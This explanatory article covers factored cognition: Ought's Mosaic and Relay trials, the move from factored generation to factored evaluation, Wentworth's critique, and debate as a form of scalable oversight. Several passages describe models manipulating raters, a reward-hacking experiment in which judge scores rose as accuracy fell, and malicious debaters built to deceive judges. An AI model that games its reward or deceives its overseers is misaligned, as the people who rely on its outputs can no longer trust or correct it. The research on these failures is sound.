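# Factored generation and factored evaluation: dividing the production of an answer or the checking of it

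## Two ways to divide a question: the answer and the check

Factored cognition means splitting a complex piece of thinking into small parts and giving each part to a worker who sees little of the whole. The worker may be a person or a machine-learning model. In factored generation, the workers produce an answer by splitting a question into subquestions, answering those, and combining the results. In factored evaluation, the workers split up the job of judging an answer that someone has already supplied.

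Most of the early experiments came from the non-profit Ought. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded it to "leverage machine learning to help people think", a phrase Open Philanthropy quoted when it gave Ought an early grant. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off its product Elicit as a separate company, that most of its staff had moved there, and that it expected to do little itself for the next few years.

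### Work that the person in charge cannot judge

In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller illustrated the problem with an everyday question: should I get laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses? Suppose many experts could help, some of them doctors and some learning algorithms, but each aims only to get a high score from the asker. For a person the score might be a payment, and for a model it is the reward in training. This does no harm if the asker can tell a good answer from a bad one, because good answers then get high scores. Otherwise, experts get high scores by giving answers that look good.

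Some tasks don't raise this difficulty. Anyone can see who won a game of Go, but it is much harder to tell whether someone has designed a great board game, or which charity does the most good. The asker can't simply wait for results, which may take ten years and still need interpreting. Checking the expert's reasoning doesn't obviously help either, since the asker delegated because the expert knows more. The same problem arises between people, as when a funder wants the best treatment for cancer but the researchers it pays also want papers and citations.

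Machine learning makes the problem more serious because training pushes a model hard towards whatever earns a good score. Training needs a signal of how well the model is doing, such as labels or rewards (OpenAI, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*). In training by imitation, a person demonstrates the task, say by labelling photographs or steering a robot arm, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its output resembles the demonstration. In training by reward, the model tries something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot's backflip, which people may be unable to perform through the robot's controls but can judge when they see it. Human scoring is slow, so developers often train a separate reward model to score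 outputs as people would, then use its scores to train the main model.

When a program can check the answer, no person has to judge it. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) used rewards from such checks to train a model that splits complex questions into simpler ones. There are also tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call some of these "beyond human scale" and mention economic policy and the security of a large computer network. The usual fallback is a measurable proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model that maximises it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

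The problem has not gone away as models have improved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research is full of "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives a more mundane example. If an AI mediator merges 1,000 people's opinions into one group statement, it is already hard to tell whether the statement rests on opinions that nobody gave. Both papers mention a possible remedy, splitting the task until each piece is small enough for someone to supervise.

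That remedy belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that may outperform them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the field has made progress in limited scenarios, but there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using its protocols in production.

### The nouns example

Ought's progress update of October 2019 gives an example of each. In the generation version, a participant reads "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and writes out the list. In the evaluation version, the participant chooses whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer to the same question.

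These examples show generation and evaluation without factoring. To factor the generation task, a worker could cut a long sentence in half, send each half to someone else with the same instruction, and join the two lists that come back. To factor the evaluation task, a worker could ask one helper whether "dog" occurs in the sentence and another whether "cat" does.

The two versions also require different amounts of work. If the sentence is "The dog chased the ball", the right list is "dog, ball", and a generation worker who leaves out "ball" has failed. The evaluation worker can correctly choose "dog" over "cat" without noticing "ball", but that choice shows only that "dog" is the better of the two answers, not that it is complete.

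### One question worked both ways

Stuhlmüller's talk suggests subquestions for the laser surgery question that someone could settle, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss and which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions. Another subquestion is what to decide, given how the options compare on those factors. A decomposition tree is the branching record of a root question, its subquestions, their subquestions and the answers passed back up.

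Here is how a generation tree for the question might look.

- The root worker sees the asker's question and, later, three short replies. This worker returns a recommendation, but never opens a Reddit post or a trial report.
  - The forum worker sees a request to list the factors in ten posts, with links to the posts. This worker returns "appearance, cost, risk of complications", and does not see the trial or know anything about the asker.
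    - Ten readers each see one post and return the factors in it. None of them sees the other nine.
  - The trial worker sees the trial report and returns the factors it mentions. The forum posts never reach this worker.
  - The weighing worker sees a summary of how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, plus whatever the root worker wrote down about the asker's preferences. This worker returns a decision with a reason, without having read any of the sources.

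The workers don't share a memory, so anything a worker needs has to be in the question or in something the question links to. If the root worker forgets to mention that the asker plays rugby, nobody further down can take it into account.

The evaluation tree starts with two existing answers. In Stuhlmüller's example, they are roughly "No, the risk of complications outweighs the benefits" and "Yes, because over ten years the surgery pays for itself and saves you time". They look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the subject.

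- The root judge sees the asker's question and the two answers. This judge returns a choice between them, without seeing the posts, the trial or the work that went into either answer.
  - The forum judge sees the subquestion about the posts, two rival replies to it ("appearance, cost, and risk of complications" and "fraud and cancer risk") and the posts themselves. This judge returns the better reply, and does not see the two answers at the root.
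  - The trial judge does the same with two rival summaries of the trial, and does not see the posts.
  - The weighing judge sees two rival decisions, each with its reason, and the comparison of surgery and glasses that the root judge has put together from the replies below. This judge returns the better decision, but never reads the sources.

Both trees have the same subquestions, but workers write the replies in the generation tree, while in the evaluation tree they choose among replies written by outside experts. A judge in this setting is a participant or model that decides whether an answer or a step is good, despite limits on its knowledge or on what it can read.

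Ought's experiments set an explicit context limit, a cap on what one participant may read or how long they may work. This limit forces them to divide the task. In the 2019 evaluation experiments, a judge could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the album review under discussion. Two experts who had read the whole review gave rival answers. The honest expert tried to give the right answer, while the malicious expert tried to get a wrong one accepted.

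### What comes out at the root

An evaluation can produce a preference between two answers, as in the examples so far. It can also produce a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer, or a score. Scores for two answers imply a preference between them, and a score plus a threshold gives a verdict. A preference alone gives neither a score nor a verdict, because both answers may be bad.

One procedure can use more than one of these. Ought (2020) showed judges single steps of an argument and asked how likely each step was to hold, from 0% to 100%. Several people judged each step, and a fixed rule combined their judgements, which is called ensembling. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the average is 25%, but Ought's 25th-percentile rule gives 17.5%, which favours the more sceptical judges. A threshold then turned each combined score into a pass or a fail. Finally, a weakest-link rule accepted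 the argument only if every step passed, so one failed step out of five was enough to reject it.

A generation tree can start from just a question, but an evaluation tree also needs at least one answer to evaluate, which can come from a human expert, a model in training or a generation tree.

The output at the root determines whether a tree is generation or evaluation, though in practice either kind can include some of the other kind of work. The root worker in the generation tree above might ask someone to check whether the list of factors is complete, but the tree is still generation because it returns a recommendation. In Stuhlmüller's talk, a judge asks for the best argument that one answer is better than the other. Somebody has to write that argument, but the tree is still evaluation because it returns a choice between the original answers.

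A generation tree could also answer the question "Which of these two answers is better?", and in such a case the distinction is mostly one of description. Ought's evaluation experiments went further, though, because they used judging at every level. When a judge asked a subquestion, the experts again gave two competing answers and a different judge had to choose between them. Ought expected that deployed systems would probably use both forms, or a mechanism that combined them.

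### From trees to trained models

A tree of workers is slow and expensive, so researchers hoped to train models on its output. A model can learn to imitate an answer from a generation tree, while a preference or score from an evaluation tree can serve as a reward.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the thought experiment behind much of this. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to up to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom also gets 15 minutes of subjective time. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, the next layer down has 10,000. Amplification means making a limited overseer more capable in this way, by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of a person or a model. The number of workers multiplies with every layer, so nobody could run a deep tree in full. Distillation is supposed to avoid the need to do so by training one fast model to reproduce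 what the slow divided process does, or to earn reward from it.

Two related proposals focus on judging answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate outputs on harder ones. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and attack the weak points in each other's case, and a judge picks the winner.

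### How the names changed

The terms took time to settle, so older documents can be misleading. When Ought (2018) presented its project in May of that year, "factored cognition" meant what is now called factored generation, in which people in isolated workspaces answer a question by asking one another subquestions. Notes attached to the transcript of that talk narrow the term to the research question of whether complex cognitive tasks can be split into small, meaningful pieces. They add that a positive answer would not amount to a method for training safe systems.

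In March 2019 Ought switched its experiments to evaluation and needed a way to distinguish this work from its original approach. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the October 2019 update, Ought now called the original approach "factored generation" and kept "factored cognition" as the umbrella term for any approach that answers hard questions by some kind of decomposition.

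## Factored generation with people: reading questions and relay programming

In late 2018, Ought ran two trials in which people tried to build answers piece by piece. In one, participants used a web app called Mosaic to split reading-comprehension questions into trees of subquestions. In the other, called Relay, programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles. Ought did not expect either trial to settle whether factored cognition works, although critics have relied on the results. Stuhlmüller later said the early experiments were meant to get "high-quality feedback on the setup, not to gather object-level data".

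### Mosaic: a reading test in 90-second pieces

Ought's *Progress update* (2018) reports that, as of July 2018, Mosaic had been tested only informally, with one person working through the whole tree. Working alone makes the task easier, because someone who writes a subquestion and then answers it remembers why they asked it. Ought wanted to know how much harder the work becomes when different people work on different parts and can't see each other's. It first planned to have a human manager assign the parts, but this turned out to be harder than expected, so the developer Zak Miller built an automatic scheduler into Mosaic.

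Ought's December *Progress update* (2018) describes the seven one-hour online sessions that followed over two months, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In all but one session, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. These questions involve reading a passage and picking the best of several answers.

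The question went into a workspace at the top of a tree. Mosaic showed each participant one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds. The participant could answer the question there or write subquestions. Each subquestion opened a new workspace with a share of the parent's time budget. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the work evenly over the top-level questions, and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the parent. In the second session, participants worked on five SAT questions this way and produced five trees.

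Suppose a question asks how a narrator's feelings about her brother change over a passage. Ninety seconds is too short to read the passage and think about it, so the root participant asks one subquestion about how the narrator feels in the opening paragraphs and another about how she feels at the end. Someone else sees only the second subquestion and the last few paragraphs, and answers "resentful". But two of the answer choices differ only in whether the narrator ends up resentful or envious. The person who read the last paragraphs could have settled this if they had known it mattered, but now the root participant has to ask again.

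Ought reported that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, roughly twelve times as long. Since each session lasted an hour, participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. If these figures measure elapsed time, as the comparison with the session length suggests, the total labour was greater still, because several people were working at once.

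Some of this difficulty comes with any division of the work, since people have to write subquestions for strangers and interpret the replies, but some came from the rules. The 90-second limit forced participants to divide the questions, but Ought thought the "frantic action" it caused might have made the questions harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting each workspace to taking in and sending out at most 400 characters, or around 70 words. This would still prevent anyone from absorbing the whole passage, but would give them time to think about the part they have.

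The other remedy was to add oracles, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. Oracles directly answer the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. In the example above, an oracle could take "Which lines mention the brother?", because people could obviously answer it by cutting the passage into pieces and searching each one. Ordinary participants' time is better spent on whether a certain line is ironic, because the answer may depend on the rest of the passage. Oracles make it possible to finish a tree within a session, but a correct answer at the root doesn't show that the whole tree would have worked without them unless their subquestions were as easy to divide as Ought assumed.

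Participants also needed shared habits, such as whether to use up the time left over in their part of the tree or hand it back. They proposed norms for cases like this but did not yet follow them consistently. Ought concluded that it needed a mostly stable group of people who could get better at decomposing questions together.

Ought concluded, with some reluctance, that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that these participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with a bit more practice and more time per question. That would have been a modest success, since one person can answer such a question in ten minutes. Factored cognition is meant to help with questions that are too big for one person, and Ought thought it likely that the sessions hadn't reached the "hard core" of the problem. Stuhlmüller made a similar admission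 in his 2018 talk, saying that his examples involved "a bit of a sleight of hand". The examples split questions into fairly concrete parts, such as the quantities in an estimate. For problems far beyond the person in charge, the workers would in effect have to specify general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which he expected to be harder.

### Relay: ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

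Mosaic made its participants divide problems into a tree. Ben Goldhaber, who built and ran Relay for Ought, wanted to see how people would divide a problem if nobody told them how. The idea for Relay came from Buck Shlegeris, who had proposed an email game in which each player works on a problem for ten minutes and then writes the message the next player will receive. Shlegeris imagined that the message would contain a list of jobs. The first player might name three possible approaches and ask for a summary of how promising each looked, and a later player would read the summaries and choose an approach.

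The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need a computer program. A simple one is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. For 5 the answer is six (4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1), but for 100 there are too many to list by hand, so the solver needs both a mathematical idea and working code. The first player started with only the problem, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes the next player took over the document and the editor. The website checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a chain had succeeded.

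The games ran from September to November 2018. Goldhaber and Owain Evans wrote them up in July 2020, according to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Ought*. By their count, 103 volunteer programmers spent 48 hours on the games, starting 40 problems and solving four. Chains of more than five people formed on 25 of the problems. The figures in the December 2018 update are slightly different. According to the update, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts in about 47 hours, 25 problems had at least five attempts, and four of the 40 problems were likewise solved.

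The players succeeded on only four of the 40 problems, but they spent little time on each. Dividing 281 attempts among 40 problems gives about seven turns each, or 70 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. An average chain therefore received about as much time as a slow solo attempt, and the 15 problems with fewer than five attempts received at most 40 minutes. Many of these chains would have failed even without any overhead from passing the work along.

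The write-up goes into detail on a few of the chains. The times below assume ten minutes a turn.

| Problem | Turns | Approximate relay time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Unsolved, with an answer off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with a bug in one line |

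Prize Strings went well compared with the solo estimate of 20 to 90 minutes, and Pandigital Step Numbers went badly. But the times for the three unsolved problems are only lower bounds, since nobody knows how many more turns they would have needed.

The 41-player chain failed to solve a puzzle that asks how many numbers below a certain size are both step numbers and pandigital. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program kept a row of true-or-false marks to record which digits had appeared, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The program would therefore have missed 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure. It was hard to understand a program of that size in ten minutes,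 let alone find the faulty line.

Someone could have caught the bug without understanding the whole program. Only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, should be counted, so a quick run on that case should have exposed the error. Testing subproblems was one of the strategies that seemed helpful to Ought. It also liked the idea of spending part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next player, and of keeping a list of which tasks were ready to start and which still needed to be made more concrete. Players invented some conventions themselves, such as labels in square brackets and strikethrough to show what the next person could skip.

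One player later described joining chains partway through. Sometimes the problem and the work so far were easy to follow. At other times the player found ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and in a few cases reading everything took the full ten minutes. The best turns came when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. On a problem about primes, for instance, the chain needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

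### Why Relay is a weak test of trees

Factored cognition depends on subtasks like that primality test, but Relay did little to produce them. In a tree, the person writing the test would receive one short question and return one piece of code. In Relay, that person received the whole problem and everything previous players had written, and had to work out what would be useful to do. The amount of text grew with every turn, while the time for reading it stayed at ten minutes. Some of the difficulty therefore came from working in sequence, and a tree might avoid it.

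Relay was also easier than a tree in one respect, because every player could see the overall task. Mosaic's participants often didn't know what their piece was for. Relay's poor result therefore doesn't show whether people can work in isolation, and a good result wouldn't have either.

The players' inexperience adds to the difficulty. Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave things in better order, instead of getting as far as they could themselves. Some of them couldn't have solved the puzzles alone however long they had, so a failed chain might reflect a lack of skill rather than the division of the work. The solo times were also estimates, since no comparable group of programmers solved the same puzzles alone under controlled conditions. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably less efficient"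 than ordinary work on Project Euler problems. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether to blame the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### Wentworth's objection: look at any company

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought in 2022 that this was far too cautious. He argued that people can't factor problems well, and that anyone who has worked for a while at a company with more than a dozen employees knows it. He called his essay an uncharitable rant and said it conveyed his intuitions, not his considered opinion. Stuhlmüller replied that an essay like that leaves other people to fix the errors and work out a more balanced view.

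Wentworth criticized the endless tree of delegating workers behind proposals such as amplification, likening it to an infinite bureaucracy. Defenders say that the workers in the tree, unlike real bureaucrats, would only be trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and bureaucracies still work badly. He thought this was mainly because coordination and good interfaces between people's jobs are scarce.

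Wentworth's best example is a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. He expects them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would. People have had this problem for centuries and have had strong financial reasons to solve it, but they haven't found a good general method.

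Another commenter reported the same thing from experience, saying that ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, and nobody will think of that unless they understand both. The project would fail if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it, and factored cognition is closer to that arrangement than to the team of ten.

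Wentworth also cited Relay as confirmation, but he misremembered some of it. He said turns lasted five minutes, though he wasn't sure; they lasted ten. He also recalled hearing in the summer of 2019 about an upcoming Ought experiment and expecting it to fail, but the relay games had ended the previous November. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. That may be a fair description of some chains, but it doesn't fit Prize Strings, where each player built on the previous player's code.

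Wentworth narrowed his claim under questioning. He agreed that plenty of problems can be split up, giving assembly lines and competitive markets as examples, and that a hundred people can get more done in a month than one person can. He was also more hopeful about dividing problems in mathematics than about dividing any that touch the real world. But he doubted that a group could do as well if each member handled only a small, simple task. He said that people using division as their main strategy for aligning AI would have to divide nearly every subproblem that came up, and that a single one they couldn't divide without missing something crucial might ruin the whole effort. This argument is stronger than the one about companies, but neither of Ought's trials provides much evidence about it, because both used small puzzles that one capable person could finish.

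### Would a tree of copies behave like a company?

One commenter thought the company argument was backwards. The commenter wrote that the value of firms backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator rises roughly in line with their number of employees, and that almost every company that sold for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success causes hiring more than hiring causes success, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. These figures are weak evidence for either side, because employees of a company can share an office and a history, which a factored tree deliberately rules out.

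Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, raised two differences between companies and trees of AI workers. Employees have different interests, even when most of them consciously mean well, and they are expensive, so companies try to employ fewer coordinators. A tree of copies of one model might have neither problem. Dai drew on the economic theory of the firm, where most explanations of inefficiency rest on the assumption that people want different things. Without that assumption, much of the inefficiency in the economic models disappears.

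Wentworth thought that a lack of information did at least as much damage as conflicting interests. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where nearly everyone wanted the same thing, and they still had many coordination problems. Another commenter supported him with a story from a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but spent hours every week negotiating over takeaways and walks with friends. They then agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of whatever they did and pay the house a fixed price per unit of risk, which ended most of the negotiation. They had been honest from the start, but had lacked an easy way to tell each other how much an activity was worth to one person and how much risk it posed to the others. Workers in a tree who each see one fragment would have the same difficulty, even if they were copies who shared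 every goal.

Wentworth described another danger, which grows with the number of workers. Someone deep in the tree might ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next worker passes it up, whether or not it is true. An enormous tree would produce many competing messages of this kind, and the ones most likely to persuade workers to pass them on would reach the root. Dai was sceptical of these trees for several reasons and accepted that coordination could still be hard for copies. But Dai thought experience with human organisations couldn't show that it would remain hard when workers had shared goals and labour was both free and unlimited.

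Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. He agreed with Dai about goals and added that a vastly larger organisation could use strategies that no human bureaucracy can. After 100 rounds of amplification, with two subquestions per worker, the tree approximates an organisation of 2<sup>100</sup> workers, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost anything by supposing that the trend reverses at some enormous size.

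Shah conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if, with everyone under the same time limit, a small team does at least slightly better than one person, a medium team better than a small one, and so on. By that standard, a Relay team should be compared with a lone programmer who has to stop after ten minutes, not one who can work for an hour and a half. A lone programmer would rarely finish a 20-to-90-minute puzzle in ten minutes, so the four solved problems are slight evidence in favour of division. They are weaker evidence if, as Wentworth heard, a single strong player sometimes did all the work in one turn.

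The poor overall result doesn't favor either man's view, because Shah had predicted it too. Shlegeris expected to solve a puzzle about cube numbers alone within five hours. Before anyone had played, Shah guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 turns. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, though he could imagine the fifth player working out the answer and ignoring the first four.

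Shah suspected, without much confidence, that the relay players could have done significantly better by agreeing on a protocol beforehand. Training people in an elaborate protocol takes more work as the group grows, whereas designers need to do that work only once for copies of one model. Wentworth accepted this difference, but said that if the case for division depends on it, testing such protocols on people should be a high priority, and he credited Ought with doing roughly that kind of work. By then Ought had long since switched to evaluation, partly because, as Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains, generation trees for any interesting task grew extremely large.

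## Why Ought turned from generation to evaluation

In October 2019, Ought gave four short reasons for switching to evaluation that March. It called evaluation a better research direction "for now". Some of its reasons are considerably stronger than others.

### Experts who already have an answer

If a person or model can already answer a question well, rebuilding the answer from small pieces takes extra work and gives the asker nothing new. The asker still needs a way to tell this answer from a bad one. Ought concluded that the asker should take answers from whoever can produce them and divide only the work of checking them. The Mosaic sessions had already shown how much work rebuilding can take.

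Ought was thinking especially of models trained end to end, which learn from whole questions and answers without anyone prescribing the steps in between. A generation tree has to compete with these models at producing answers, while an evaluation tree can use them as its experts. In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller similarly suggested finding experts who could in principle solve the problem, then giving them robust incentives to solve it.

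Ought made this argument conditional on someone being able to evaluate what the models produce. The argument also assumes that an expert or model has a good answer. If none does, an evaluation tree can at best pick the least bad answer available, while a generation tree might still produce a good one.

### The Sudoku argument

Ought also argued that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Someone solving a Sudoku has to find a digit for every empty square, and may not notice a mistake until many squares later. Someone checking the finished grid only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the original clues are still in place, which doesn't require knowing how the solver did it. If other tasks are like this, people can supervise work they couldn't do themselves, so the same limited workers should get further by evaluating than by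 generating.

Ought claimed only that checking an answer is easier than generating one in "many cases". No rules define a good answer about laser eye surgery as completely as the rules of Sudoku define a correct solution. Neither the Mosaic trial nor the Relay trial compared checking with generating, so they couldn't show whether checking is easier for open-ended questions.

### How a generation tree turns into evaluation

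Ought also turned to evaluation because generation trees are large. Experimenters can shrink a tree by using oracles, the fully informed participants from the Mosaic trials, to answer some of the subquestions. They can then let an adversary choose which parts the ordinary workers do. Ought argued that an experiment with both changes is already close to evaluation.

We can check this with a tree that has five layers below the root, where every worker above the bottom layer asks three subquestions. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 workspaces. The experimenters now change it step by step.

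1. They add oracles. In each layer, ordinary workers expand one of the three subquestions and oracles answer the other two. This leaves 6 workspaces for ordinary workers and 10 oracle replies. The tree is still generation, because the root worker writes an answer. But a correct answer now shows only that the workers can handle one of the 243 paths from the root to the bottom.
2. They let an adversary choose the path. Cooperative participants might pick an easy one. The adversary wins by finding a subquestion that the workers can't answer by dividing it, and so looks for the hardest. If a well-informed adversary fails, the experimenters learn something about the other 242 paths too.
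3. They decide who has won. For this they have to compare the workers' reply with the right one, which an oracle can supply. Nobody needs the workers' reply as an answer any more. Its purpose is to test whether divided work can support an answer that someone already has.

The only part of generation left is that the workers write their own replies. Two more changes would produce Ought's evaluation experiments. The adversary would propose a wrong answer instead of just pointing to a difficult subquestion, and the worker would choose between that answer and the oracle's. So Ought was right to call the two settings close, although the argument does not require an experimenter to make these last two changes.

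Those changes do remove one weakness. In a generation trial, everyone trusts the oracle, who spares the experimenters work that a real system would still have to do. In an evaluation trial, the honest expert takes over the oracle's role, but the judge doesn't know which expert to trust and the other expert can challenge any reply, so a real system could use the same arrangement.

The Alignment Newsletter took Ought's point to be mainly that evaluation makes it easier to save time by following a single branch instead of every branch. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the same idea on the podcast AXRP (2021). In her account, one debater has a whole tree of questions and answers in their head, and the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. Irving describes amplification and debate as ways to speed up the evaluation of a large computation.

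The saving depends on the adversary knowing where to look. If one of the 243 bottom replies in the example is wrong, a random path reaches it about 0.4% of the time, while an adversary who knows where it is can go straight there. Ought soon found that its evaluation trees grew too large as well.

### Imperfect copies

Ought's remaining reason was that it considered factored generation on its own an incomplete way to train models. A generation tree produces an example for a model to imitate. If the model can't copy the example exactly, it could make many imperfect copies. To tell which is best, developers would need some way to measure how far each copy is from the example. An evaluation tree ranks the model's attempts directly, and its preferences or scores can serve as a reward.

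Christiano's *Against mimicry* illustrates how imitating an example as closely as possible can go badly wrong, using a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks in 10 seconds, and it can also fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

The person never takes 10 seconds, so a robot that stacks slowly never matches the person's behaviour, while one that always fails matches it 5% of the time. By that measure, the best imitation is to fail every time. KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, gives the same result. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the person's, it is infinite for any robot that sometimes stacks slowly, but only ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for one that always fails. But anyone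 judging the results would prefer the slow, successful robot.

Christiano grants that imitation is attractive because a perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes. But an imperfect copy has no such guarantee, and in this example the user wants the robot to do something the user never does. One remedy he suggests is to maximise a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. This would bring back a judge, as Ought recommends. Stuhlmüller likewise came to think that developers would probably need to train systems by reward to be competitive.

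### If checking were no easier

If checking an answer always took as much work as producing one, the Sudoku argument would fail, but most of the case for switching to evaluation would remain.

The argument from existing experts would be weaker if checking an answer took as much work as producing it, because an asker who checked every answer would save no effort by using experts. But the asker doesn't have to check them all. If producing and checking an answer each take an hour, an asker who gets 100 answers from experts and checks ten at random spends ten hours rather than the 100 needed to produce them. Experts who don't know which ten will be checked have a reason to do them all well. Ought later said it eventually wanted untrained judges to spot-check complex arguments from experts.

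The argument about tree size would still hold as advice on how to run experiments, since it depends on whether an adversary can find the weak branch. The argument about training would hold in full, because a model that copies imperfectly still needs a score, even if the score takes a lot of work to produce.

Unreliable checks would do far more damage than checks that take a lot of work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment in which a language model did mathematics tasks with another model's judgements as its reward. The judge's scores kept rising during training, while the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. A reward favours the better of two attempts only if the judge ranks them correctly, so an evaluation experiment has to test how easily someone can fool the judge.

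### What each kind of trial has to show

In July 2019, Paul Christiano, who donated to Ought and sat on its board, stated the question behind the new experiments. Someone wants experts to work on hard problems, but the work is too complex for this person to evaluate. Could this person divide the evaluation into smaller pieces, delegate each piece to other experts, and reward good work on the pieces "using the same mechanism"? The work of these other experts has to be evaluated too, because they may also care only about their reward.

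In the earlier trials, Ought (2018) let Mosaic participants do whatever they wanted within the app's rules to answer the overall question, and everyone wanted the group to succeed. Such a trial succeeds if the participants have one strategy that works. In an evaluation trial, the judge's strategy has to lead to the honest answer against every malicious strategy.

Moving from generation to evaluation changes how the results can be interpreted. When a group solves a reading question in pieces, the finished tree shows a way to divide at least that question. A failed attempt shows less, because a more practised group might have succeeded. In an evaluation trial, a single win for the honest expert is weak evidence, since the malicious expert may have overlooked a better lie. A win for the malicious expert can be more informative, because if the same trick works repeatedly, the experimenters have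 a concrete reason to reject the judge's procedure. Another procedure might still defeat the trick, though, and if the judge simply misread a quotation, the win reveals little about the procedure or the trick.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, defines what would count as a result in the debate trials they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. A positive result would be a form of debate that works reliably on the hardest questions, against the most devious dishonest strategies they could come up with. The ideal negative result would be a clearly defined problem that makes debate impossible for some class of questions. Failing that, they would accept a single question with a dishonest strategy that reliably wins on it.

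No finite number of contests can cover every malicious strategy. If a judge picks the honest answer in all 20 contests, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows an error rate of up to about 14%. That limit applies only to malicious experts who play the way these did. More contests with the same people would lower the limit, but wouldn't rule out a trick that none of them had thought of.

Experimenters therefore try to strengthen the malicious side. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Ought gave the malicious expert many advantages to simulate a very powerful opponent. In the OpenAI trials, the dishonest debater could choose which disputed objection to debate in the next round. In August 2020 Barnes also advertised for people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would play against trained honest debaters, so that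 an honest debater's loss was less likely to be due to inexperience. If they found no problem with the debate method, Barnes planned to involve more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

These advantages make an honest win more convincing but a loss harder to interpret, because the honest expert might have won on equal terms. They also can't show how the method would hold up against a debater much more skilled than any person, and Barnes and colleagues admitted that even a positive result might leave them uncertain about this.

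Honesty is the best strategy in a debate if the judge prefers it more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. Barnes and colleagues still aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and this target was quicker to test than a small statistical difference from a baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) later measured the advantage more directly, by scoring a method on how effectively it favours truth-telling over deception.

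Ought's trials could show whether judges would pick the honest answer, but not whether experts who cared only about their score would discover this and become honest. Answering Christiano's question requires both. Ought assigned the honest and malicious roles itself, and told the malicious expert to give a plausible answer that anyone who read the whole article would clearly see was wrong. When asked whether the honest expert received a reward, Stuhlmüller said that this was the long-run plan, but that for the moment Ought relied on participants to do the right thing.

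### Using both

Ought didn't expect evaluation to replace generation in deployed systems, and it planned to test a combination of the two.

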